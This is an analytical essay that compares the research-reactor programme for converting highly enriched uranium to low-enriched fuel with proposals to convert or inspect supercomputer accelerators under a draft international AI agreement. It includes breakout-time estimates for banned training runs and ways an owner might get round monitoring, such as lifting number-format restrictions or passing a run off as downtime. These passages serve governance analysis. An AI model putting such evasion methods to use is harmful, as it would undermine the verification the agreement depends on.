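The programme counted closures as well as conversions in its total, which hid the slowdown for a while. It recorded 18 conversions and 6 closures from 2004 to 2008, then 9 conversions and 17 closures from 2009 to 2014. The total therefore grew at nearly the same rate, although half as many reactors changed fuel. The National Academies' text gives 19 closures instead of 17. The difference is probably two Russian reactors, MR and TIBR, which the James Martin Center lists as closed but the Academies' table omits.

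Owners shut these reactors mostly because they were obsolete, had no work or cost too much, rather than because of the programme. Officials began counting closures only in 2004, so some of that year's apparent acceleration came from the change in counting.

The total also overstates progress, because a reactor counts as converted once it receives its first LEU assembly. At the University of Michigan, operators took three years to replace the rest of the core. Other reactors took much longer, by the James Martin Center's dates. Austria's TRIGA reactor received its first LEU in 1980, and its operators removed the last HEU assembly in 2012. Mexico's TRIGA began in 1968, ten years before the programme existed, and also finished in 2012.

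The total also includes two reactors, closed in 2014, that propelled the Russian icebreaker Rossiya and did no research. It includes at least 11 converted reactors that later closed and no longer supply neutrons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a much lower figure than the American programme. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports 71 conversions, 28 closures and 72 reactors still running on HEU. The IAEA's 2020 article also gave 71 conversions, but 31 closures.

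The James Martin Center's list explains the difference between the American and IAEA figures. It names all 107 facilities the American programme had counted by February 2021: 72 converted reactors, 31 closed reactors and 4 plants that make medical isotopes. According to the National Academies, one of the 72, the Russian facility PhS-5, had closed rather than converted. Counting it as a closure gives 71 conversions and 32 closures. Excluding the French reactor ORPHEE, which closed in 2021, leaves 31 closures, and both totals then match the IAEA's 2020 figures.

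| Entries in the American total | Number |
|---|---|
| Reactors converted by February 2021 | 71 |
| Reactors closed by February 2021 | 32 |
| Isotope plants converted or closed by February 2021 | 4 |
| One more reactor and one more isotope plant | 2 |
| Kyoto University Critical Assembly, counted in 2024 and 2025 | 2 |
| Total | 111 |

The fourth row comes from an earlier total of 109, which NNSA broke down into 104 reactors and 5 isotope plants. NNSA and the IAEA hardly disagree about the facts, because the IAEA's total of 71 covers only reactors that had changed fuel by about 2020, while the American total of 111 also includes closures, isotope plants and later work.

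The number of reactors still using HEU is less certain. The James Martin Center put it above 80 in 2021, but its list of 80 includes both Oak Ridge's reactor and Russia's MIR.M1 twice. It also includes Russia's BR-10 and Japan's Fast Critical Assembly, which the same paper counts as closed. Removing the duplicates and the closed reactors leaves 76, close to the IAEA's 72.

### A few reactors use most of the HEU

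Counting reactors also gives a tiny teaching reactor the same weight as a large one. The small reactors that China built need only about a kilogram of HEU over their lifetimes. Belgium's BR2 uses between 29 and 39 kg of fresh HEU every year, according to two estimates from the James Martin Center.

Reistad and Hustveit estimated in *HEU Fuel Cycle Inventories* that the first 48 reactors to convert had cut HEU consumption by 278 kg a year, while the remaining research reactors still used more than 750 kg. Three decades of work had therefore reduced the total by about 27 per cent. The average converted reactor had used less than 6 kg a year, so converting BR2 alone would save as much as converting five to seven average ones. The data are old, but the pattern has probably not changed much, because the largest users are still waiting for low-enriched fuel. The National Academies also found that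 a small number of reactors use most of the HEU.

The programme converted reactors roughly in order of ease, starting with those that could use existing fuels. Ranking them by uranium consumption would have directed more money to the dense fuels earlier, but it would have neglected critical assemblies such as Kyoto's. These use up almost no uranium, yet one site can hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms in barely used fuel. The Academies therefore recommended that the programme report the amount of HEU stored at reactor sites and the amount shipped to them each year, as well as the number of reactors.

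### Munich and the other European reactors

The FRM II reactor near Munich is the clearest case of an avoidable holdout. Argonne proposed an LEU design for it eight years before it started up in 2004. The Technical University of Munich built it for HEU anyway, at a time when other countries had largely stopped building such reactors. The Bavarian government then accepted conversion only if the reactor lost less than 5 per cent of its performance and its core structure did not change. No fuel available at the time could meet those conditions.

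The German government promised to reduce the enrichment to 50 per cent by 2010, then postponed the deadline to 2018 and missed that too. Russia went on supplying fuel, which weakened American pressure. In 2019 the Green party in Bavaria asked the state's environment ministry to shut down the reactor until it used uranium enriched to less than 50 per cent. The university agreed that year to work with American laboratories on converting it.

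World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026) reports that the French company Framatome made the first two foil plates at their final size in November 2026. They contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, so they show that Framatome can make the plates but not how the plates behave in a reactor. Framatome will next make a test assembly with uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, and irradiation tests are due in 2028. If no further tests were needed, and if these tests and the regulators' review took as long as the National Academies estimate for other fuels, approval would come between about 2031 and 2035.

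BR2's conversion has been repeatedly postponed over the past twenty years. In 2006 the American government licensed the export of 85.5 kg of HEU, expecting it to last until the reactor's planned conversion in 2010. The reactor did not convert, so the government licensed more in 2010 and another 134 kg in 2017. Each licence complied with the 1992 export law.

BR2 was especially hard to analyse because its operators rearrange the core between cycles to suit their users. The reactor runs seven 30-day cycles a year and makes about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. Engineers had to show that the new fuel was safe across the whole range of core arrangements, not just one. According to gHale, more than a dozen Argonne specialists have worked on this over a decade. The operator has now applied for permission to convert, hopes to receive it in 2027, and would start changing the fuel soon afterwards.

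The operators of France's high-flux reactor at Grenoble promised to convert in 1998, but France had begun to receive Russian HEU by then and they suspended the work. The Jules Horowitz Reactor, still under construction in the south of France when the James Martin Center described it in 2021, was designed for uranium-molybdenum fuel. That fuel was late, so the French atomic energy commission planned to start with silicide enriched to 27 per cent, modestly above the limit, and promised to convert when a dense LEU fuel is ready. Delays in developing LEU fuel can therefore cause new exceptions as well as prolong old ones.

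### The six American facilities

Six high-performance facilities in the United States are still waiting for low-enriched fuel: the reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Advanced Test Reactor and its critical assembly in Idaho, and the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge. The operators at MIT, Missouri and NIST submitted preliminary safety analyses between 2014 and 2017 and have been waiting for the foil fuel since.

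NNSA has tried to soften the effect of conversion on the reactors' users. At NIST it is helping to pay for a new cold source that uses liquid deuterium at about −250 °C and should make up for the 10 per cent of flux that engineers expect the reactor to lose. About 90 per cent of the Advanced Test Reactor's work is classified research for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, so its conversion depends on the Navy's needs as well as those of civilian scientists.

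Some of these reactors may close because of age before they convert. MIT's reactor has run since 1958, and the Advanced Test Reactor since 1967, according to GAO (2026). Nuclear Engineering International noted in 2016 that the American high-performance reactors were 50 to 60 years old and reaching the end of their useful lives. If regulators approve the foil between 2029 and 2031, MIT's reactor will be more than 70 years old when it converts. If an owner gave up waiting and closed a reactor, the programme would still count it in its total.

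### Russia, and governments that bargain with HEU

Russia has more HEU-fuelled reactors than any other country. In 2016 the National Academies counted 32 in operation there, over 40 per cent of the civilian total. In 2021 the James Martin Center, probably using a wider definition, counted 43 facilities, more than half of the total.

Most Russian reactors could convert with fuels that exist or soon will, so fuel is not the main obstacle there. American-funded studies found conversion feasible for all six reactors they covered, but only Argus changed fuel, and in 2021 the other five had no plans to. The Academies concluded that Russian officials gave conversion a low priority because they trusted their guards and fences, and because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons gains little from removing HEU that it could replace at will.

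The James Martin Center interviewed experts on Russia's programme, who disagreed about who had stopped it. One called the halt a political decision. Another knew of no official decision and thought reactor operators had blocked the programme by arguing that they would lose neutrons. The Center doubts that argument, partly because of its own 2013 survey of 33 operators who had converted. Fewer than 8 per cent reported even a slight detriment to the overall operation of their reactors, although a third complained of a change in flux. Many named public acceptance as the greatest benefit. But these operators had agreed to convert, and mostly ran reactors that suited the existing fuels, so their experience is weak evidence about SM-3, Russia's counterpart to the High Flux Isotope Reactor, which the Academies agree could not convert without a loss.

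SM-3 also delays the conversion of two smaller reactors, RBT-6 and RBT-10/2, which run on its partly used fuel. They could run on LEU, but their owner has no reason to buy any while SM-3 supplies their fuel for free.

The number of HEU reactors in Russia has fallen mainly because their owners closed them. The Academies expected more critical assemblies to shut as computer simulations replaced their experiments. Scientific computing has helped to reduce HEU use here, so a cap on AI chips that made simulations slower or more expensive could slow the closures. However, in 2021 Russia began raising the power of PIK, a large new research reactor near St Petersburg that runs on HEU.

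Some governments have kept HEU as political leverage. Belarus had agreed to send its stock to Russia but stopped in 2011 in retaliation for American and European sanctions. South Africa runs its reactor on LEU but has kept its own HEU, which one study put at 700 to 750 kg in 2014. President Obama wrote to President Zuma more than once and offered 350 kg of LEU in return, but Zuma refused. South African officials see the material as a symbol of sovereignty and as leverage for nuclear disarmament. Sanctions and diplomatic disputes have also delayed conversion of the small Chinese-built reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria, although Ghana and Nigeria have already converted reactors of the same design.

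Kazakhstan has been willing to convert its IGR reactor, but doing so requires developing a fuel for that reactor alone. IGR produces short, intense pulses and holds its uranium in graphite, so none of the plate fuels fits. *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026), from the National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, reports that the center's engineers have made experimental assemblies and full-size graphite blocks with LEU and are now working out how to produce them in a factory.

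### An American experiment that would use HEU again

The United States has also planned an exception for itself, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, which would dissolve uranium in hot liquid salt to test a design for future power stations. The Department of Energy agreed to supply it with more than 600 kg of weapon-grade uranium, about 80 per cent of what Reistad and Hustveit estimate all the world's research reactors used in a year.

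*U.S. Plan to Put Weapons-Grade Uranium in a Civilian Reactor Is Dangerous*, an opinion article published in Scientific American during the Biden administration, reports that the government would pay $90 million of the project's $113 million cost, and that the Department chose HEU to keep the reactor small and produce less waste. The commercial version would run on LEU, so the technology does not depend on HEU. Three former members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among the experts who asked the Department to stop until it had an LEU design.

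The article predicts that other countries will refuse to give up HEU if the United States uses it. That is hard to test, since Germany and Russia built HEU reactors while the United States was refraining from doing so. But American officials had spent decades telling foreign operators that a smaller core did not justify using HEU, and they would find that harder to argue after accepting the same reason at home. In the early 1990s the United States planned another HEU research reactor, and the Clinton administration cancelled it after opponents objected to the fuel.

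### How long a scientific computer lasts

Oak Ridge keeps its reactor far longer than its supercomputers. The High Flux Isotope Reactor has run since the mid-1960s. The Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2019, and its successor, Summit, from 2018 to 2024. Frontier has since taken over, and Oak Ridge has already ordered its replacement. In the roughly 20 years between the first target date for the foil and its likely approval, the laboratory will have installed three or four generations of supercomputers.

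Reactor conversions were delayed mainly because engineers had to fit each new fuel into a core that was often decades old. Computing centres would avoid this problem because they replace their machines and cooling, and often their buildings, every six or seven years. If no suitable processor exists at one replacement, one might exist by the next.

Regular hardware replacement would also make conversion easier to undo. A reactor converted to LEU tends to stay converted, because going back would require a new safety analysis and a willing supplier. A computing centre that bought converted processors in 2028 could buy ordinary accelerators in 2034 without modifying anything, so a government would have to win the argument for conversion again at every purchase.

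### Where the computing power is

Scientific computing is concentrated in a few large machines, much as HEU use is concentrated in a few reactors. In the June 2025 edition of the TOP500, the ten fastest machines had about 54 per cent of the combined Linpack speed of all 500. Eight of the ten, with about 46 per cent of the total, belonged to governments or public research institutes. Their share of public computing was even larger, because the 500 include many company machines. The ranking leaves out machines whose owners do not take part, which then included China's most powerful ones, and Linpack overstates how well large machines run programs limited by memory access. Still, a few purchases determine what hardware a large part of public science runs on.

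A conversion programme for computers could therefore start with the largest machines, whereas the reactor programme started with the easiest reactors. That would remove far more AI capacity per conversion. El Capitan alone has as much total processing performance (TPP) as 2,800 clusters at the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Small clusters would matter mainly if their owners combined them, much as critical assemblies matter for the highly enriched uranium they hold rather than the amount they use.

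### What laboratories have been buying

Announcements from 2025 show that public laboratories were moving away from conversion. The TPP figures below use the chips' peak rates.

| Machine | Announced | Main processor | TPP of each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US | May 2025 | Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 |
| FugakuNEXT, RIKEN, Japan | August 2025 | Nvidia GPUs of a later generation | – |
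| Discovery, Oak Ridge, US | October 2025 | AMD MI430X | about 36,800 |
| Mission, Los Alamos, US | October 2025 | Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 |
| Solstice, Argonne, US | October 2025 | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | about 40,000 |
| Alice Recoque, France | November 2025 | AMD MI430X | about 36,800 |

Every chip with a known TPP has at least twice the H100's 15,840. Argonne, which has done more than any other laboratory to convert reactors, planned the largest of these machines, Solstice. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips, from the generation between the H100 and Rubin, would have the TPP of about 250,000 H100s, more than five times El Capitan's.

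Two of the machines use the MI430X, so some laboratories still pay for a chip designed for simulation when they can get one.

The purchases of 2026 that come closest to conversion are either small or made under unusual conditions. Sandia and Los Alamos have only a few of NextSilicon's chips. China built LineShine without GPUs while American export controls limited its choice, so LineShine is weak evidence that laboratories with a free choice would give up GPUs.

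These orders resemble the decision to build FRM II for HEU. A laboratory has the most freedom before it signs a contract, and each order will fix its hardware for years. Oak Ridge expects to receive Discovery in 2028, and RIKEN expects FugakuNEXT to start operating around 2030. If governments adopted a purchase rule in 2027 but honoured existing contracts, and the machines ran for six or seven years, the last would retire in about 2036 or 2037. That is slightly later than the end date for reactors, even though the computers could convert at their first replacement.

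### Which computers would be last

Machines that scientists use mainly to train neural networks would be the hardest to convert, because a substitute that trained them equally well would undermine the limits on AI chips. Officials would have to close such a machine, exempt it or accept that it could not convert. Of these outcomes, only closure would have counted towards the reactor programme's total.

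Weapons laboratories would probably resist conversion too. El Capitan and Mission belong to NNSA, which needs them to assess the American nuclear arsenal without testing it. Substitute chips could suit some of this work, which needs fast FP64 arithmetic, but NNSA would be reluctant to slow the work down or let outsiders check the hardware. Reactors that do defence work joined the conversion list only after 2009.

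Governments outside the agreement would have little reason to convert. A government that gave up its accelerators would lose an asset, and the South African case suggests that some would keep them for bargaining even without an urgent use for them. Private owners might also find a gap in the rules, as General Electric did with its small reactor in California.

Officials running a similar programme for AI chips could repeat the reactor programme's counting errors. Under its rules, a centre that installed one rack of converted processors beside its old GPUs would count as converted. Oak Ridge's retirement of Summit in 2024 would count as a closure, even though Frontier, which has several times Summit's total processing performance (TPP), was already running in its place. A better measure would be the combined TPP of the accelerators each owner still holds, reported every year. Officials would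 also need to know where the retired chips went.

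## Converting computers or inspecting their use

If a laboratory refuses to convert, governments could leave its accelerators in place and send inspectors to check what it computes. The choice was similar for research reactors. When the conversion programme began, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting many of them, and their owners posted guards. The United States still wanted to remove the highly enriched uranium (HEU), for reasons that apply only partly to computers.

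### Why inspected reactors still had to convert

Guards protect nuclear fuel from thieves, while IAEA inspectors check whether governments have diverted it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists the agency's aims as detecting any diversion of nuclear material and deterring governments through the risk of early detection. Inspectors count fuel and check seals and cameras, but they cannot stop a government that decides to take the fuel.

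HEU is also easy to steal once a thief gets past the guards. It is only weakly radioactive, so it is fairly safe to handle and hard for the authorities to detect, according to the James Martin Center. A 1998 Los Alamos study found that about 20 kg of uranium enriched to 94 per cent is a critical mass inside a four-inch shell of natural uranium. As metal, that amount fills about a litre. Radiation protects used fuel better, but within months it may no longer be strong enough to incapacitate a thief. The US government spent more on removing HEU after the attacks of September 2001, which made nuclear terrorism seem more likely.

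The main concern with governments was time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of fresh HEU within one month, of HEU in used fuel within three months, and of LEU within a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these periods roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into a weapon. The estimates assume that the country has already built its secret workshops, tested the process and finished the other parts of the bomb. Converting a reactor to LEU therefore gives inspectors up to 12 times as long to notice a diversion.

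In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to divert the country's inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, recounts the plan from Iraqi documents and his own part in the later inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq had almost 14 kg of fresh enriched uranium from Russia, as well as French uranium enriched to 93 per cent, of which 11.9 kg was lightly irradiated and almost half a kilogram was fresh. The IAEA made its routine inspection in November, and Iraq planned to take the fuel afterwards.

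By January 1991 Iraqi engineers were ready to start extracting the uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but allied bombing stopped them. They were already months behind schedule, and Albright thinks they could not have finished a device before that summer or the end of the year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an IAEA estimate that the plan could have yielded about 25 kg of HEU, enough for one low-yield bomb.

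The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reported that when inspectors returned after the war, they learned that Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. The Iraqis showed them where it was but did not mention the bomb plan. The plan became public in August 1995, when the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Iraq had wanted a weapon by April 1991. The inspectors had accounted for the fuel in November 1990 and had seen no hint of the plan.

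LEU fuel would have left Iraq much further from a bomb. Fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent with the same amount of uranium-235 would have weighed around 100 kg, less than a critical mass even inside a thick reflector. Iraq would have had to enrich it further, and its first enrichment plant was not due to produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium until at least 1992. The CIA later estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb if sanctions and inspections ended. Albright thought material obtained illicitly abroad could cut this to less than a year.

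### Theft and seizure of computers

Accelerators are much harder to steal in useful quantities than highly enriched uranium. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and in standard servers they weigh about 160 tonnes and draw about 13 megawatts. A thief who took a few servers could train small models but nothing close to a frontier model. AI Frontiers mentions reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, so a patient buyer might collect enough for a frontier model.

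Someone who breaks into a supercomputer's network can use its chips remotely or copy a trained model onto a disk. Conversion would reduce what the intruder could do with the chips, but it would not protect a trained model stored on the computer.

Iraq is better compared to a government that takes over a computer on its own territory. Iraq had to dissolve fuel, extract the uranium, make metal parts and finish a bomb design. A government with a supercomputer could prepare software and training data in advance using few chips, then load them and start training within hours. Most of the warning would therefore have to come during the training run, so the amount of warning would depend largely on how long the run takes.

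### Inspection under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues chose inspection over removing the chips. Their draft agreement would give each country 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agreement's technical body certified its destruction.

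A large data centre could stay where it is, remain privately owned, and continue any non-AI work as well as permitted AI work such as running old models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The draft explicitly permits AI research for specific applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general AI.

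Inspectors would work on site, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some jobs to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that power draw may help distinguish developing an AI model from running one. It also suggests checking a building's design, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

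The draft would let sensitive sites such as military computing centres use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors, which would matter to weapons laboratories. But if inspectors could not establish that a machine was complying, its owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring devices built into the chips are probably two to five years away, so for now the choice would be between constant on-site inspection and shutdown.

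Some of the draft's methods suit AI companies better than scientists. Chips joined by slow cables can still run trained models but cannot train large ones, at least with the methods of 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls limits on the speed of these connections promising, though with numerous drawbacks. Slow connections would be a severe problem for a supercomputer, since the chips in a large simulation must exchange data at every step.

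Scher and colleagues also want owners to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated hardware, because mixing them makes it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. They concede that this separation is not strictly necessary and may not be worth the trouble. It is impossible in JUPITER, El Capitan and LineShine, where a single module or chip does the work of both kinds of hardware.

Another clause would let inspectors restrict the number formats that chips may use, to tell AI work from other work. This would in effect convert computers through software, so nobody would have to buy new hardware. An H100 restricted to FP64 and FP32 would train AI models about 15 times more slowly than in FP16 but would run most simulations as before.

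An owner might remove the restriction. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card designed to run slowly when mining cryptocurrency, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit. A government would have more skill and a stronger motive than cryptocurrency miners. Removing the circuits that handle short number formats would be much harder to undo.

### How long a breakout would take

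Breakout time is how long an owner would need to turn permitted machines to a forbidden use. For a training run, it is the number of operations divided by the speed of the whole machine. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations a second, and achieves 35 per cent of that peak. The time to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans a run, is:

10^24 / (10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35) = about 289,000 seconds, or 3.3 days

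Conversion would cut an H100's total processing performance (TPP) by a factor of 3.7 to 7.3. If training slowed by the same factor, the times would be:

| Training run (FLOP) | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 8 hours | 1.2 to 2.4 days |
| 10^24 | 3.3 days | 12 to 24 days |
| 10^25 | 1 month | 4 to 8 months |
| 10^26 | 11 months | 3.4 to 6.7 years |

Whether the extra time helps depends on how quickly governments can respond. If they needed two weeks to discover a run and stop it, they would be too late for a 10^23 run whether or not the machine had been converted, and they would have enough time to stop a 10^26 run even on the original chips. Conversion would give them enough time to stop a 10^24 run, but only if it made the chips more than about four times slower. On a machine ten times as large, this would apply to a 10^25 run instead.

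Governments may take longer than two weeks to intervene when another government breaks the rules openly. Scher and colleagues say their methods for detecting secret violations cannot prevent open ones, and that preventing those would require sanctions or, in the end, action to disable the chips. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the coalition took more than five months to start bombing. If governments took that long to act, a converted machine could finish a 10^24 run and possibly a 10^25 run first.

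Conversion would also make secret runs easier to detect. A 10^24 run takes 0.9 per cent of a year on the original 10,000 chips, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the machine's time to rule one out. On the converted machine the run would take at least 3.4 per cent of a year, so they would need to account for about 97 per cent. Supercomputers often spend more than 1 per cent of their time idle or under repair, so a run on the original machine could be easier to pass off as downtime.

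These estimates are rough. If training used 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as MIRI assumes, the original machine would reach 10^24 in 28 hours and the converted one in four to nine days. But weaker chips would spend more time waiting for each other, and chips without short number formats would slow training by more than their TPP suggests. The estimates also ignore the failed attempts that usually precede a successful run and any other chips the owner could rent or had hidden.

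Better training methods would steadily reduce the benefit of conversion. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving in computation. At that rate, better methods would cancel out a 3.7-fold slowdown in about 14 months and a 7.3-fold slowdown in about 22 months. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

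### Inspectors, converted chips, or both

Inspecting how computers are used is more intrusive than converting them. The draft would require the operator of any training run that needs approval to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree to the run. A simulation would not need approval, but inspectors would have to see enough of it to be sure it was not AI training. This could expose unpublished results, a company's designs or weapons secrets. With converted hardware, inspectors could test a sample of the chips, count the rest and mostly ignore what the chips computed.

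A converted machine also stays converted if the inspectors leave, as they left Iraq in December 1998. Ordinary accelerators could be used for training the day the inspectors left. But conversion does nothing about undeclared machines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

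Inspection is probably cheaper than conversion at large sites. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people. At €150,000 a year each, they would cost €4.5 million over six years, compared with roughly €30 million to convert JUPITER at the end of its hardware's life. Separate American and Chinese teams would double the staffing cost, and monitoring equipment would add more. But at a university with 50 H100s, worth about $1.6 million, a single post would cost about three times as much as the machine.

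Conversion could remove many such clusters from inspection. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and between 59 and 117 converted chips would have the same TPP as 16 H100s. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly desirable to exclude data centres that cannot support large training runs, since this would leave fewer sites to check. But they doubt that such a threshold would keep working, because better methods make small clusters more capable and developers can combine several of them.

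The draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is another obstacle, because 59 converted H100s would still have 4,720 gigabytes. Governments could raise the limit for scientific machines, but it is meant to prevent secret training across several sites.

Inspection would do less harm to science than conversion, as long as the machines stayed on. Researchers would keep their accelerators and could still train models to predict protein structures or the weather, with approval for the larger ones. The main danger is the shutdown rule, under which a climate centre could lose its whole machine because inspectors could not verify what a few of its users were doing. Inspectors would have less reason to shut down a converted machine. Inspection would also require the centre to declare its location, and according to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, gathering chips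 in known places would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty.

The two approaches work best together at large centres that convert only part of their hardware. Inspectors could concentrate on the remaining accelerators, kept in a separate room, and check that nobody had installed more in the converted part. Similarly, the IAEA still inspects reactors that run on LEU, but it has more time to detect a diversion than with HEU.

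Conversion alone might be enough for a small cluster that only runs simulations. A machine that exists to train AI models could continue its work under inspection, but not after conversion.

Scher and colleagues rejected the harsher option of destroying the chips because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use. Conversion would harm science less than destruction would, but it would also gain much less time.

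### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think nuclear policy is a poor guide to AI in general. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that the two technologies are very different and that a body like the IAEA would not suit AI. In the AI Frontiers article, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz give more detailed reasons. They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is weapons. They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees.

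They argue mainly that AI has no scarce input comparable to enriched uranium or plutonium. They consider chips the closest equivalent, but they expect chipmaking to become less concentrated, and export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes. They would rather build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

China's LineShine supercomputer, which uses processors designed in China, supports the point about substitutes. But the contrast with uranium is weaker than Kahn and Horowitz suggest. Natural uranium is fairly common but hard to enrich. Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods, spent more than $1 billion, and still had no HEU of its own in 1990. For both enriched uranium and chips, the scarce thing is the industrial skill to make them, which a determined country can acquire over time.

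A clearer difference between chips and uranium is that people can use chips remotely. A country that converted its own supercomputers could rent accelerators abroad. The draft would let even non-members rent chips from members, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues say governments could ban this. Remote access could also make conversion easier, because a laboratory with a converted machine could train its neural networks on an inspected one elsewhere.

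Trained models that have been copied or published are a more serious problem for conversion. Even if scientists converted every public supercomputer in a country, its government could use the machines' fast memory to run a powerful one. Inspectors would also find this hard to police. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 did not obviously pose this danger, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Models have improved considerably since then.

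Hatz found similar objections throughout the 43 works she reviewed. Many writers doubted that inspectors could monitor software as they monitor nuclear material, and some thought AI was developing too fast for international institutions. Others noted that private companies lead AI development and that no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about the risks. Sastry and colleagues accepted the comparison between chips and uranium but pointed out that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation.

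Hatz answers that nuclear history still offers theories for analysing rivalry between states, shows which policies failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* likewise argues that such comparisons have some value, partly as a warning that an unrestrained race spreads unsafe technology.

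This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy a particular mechanism such as conversion, which would have to work on real chips. Hatz also selected works that drew lessons from the nuclear field and left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Her sample therefore probably favours writers who find the comparison useful.

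Two works in her review bear on the choice between conversion and inspection. Baker, a co-author of the 2025 study of verification, argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Hickey concluded from the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles that verification is easier when permitted systems look different from forbidden ones. A processor without fast low-precision arithmetic would differ from a forbidden chip in a way a laboratory could measure. An H100 is the same chip whether it is running a climate model or training a language model, so inspectors have to monitor how it is used.
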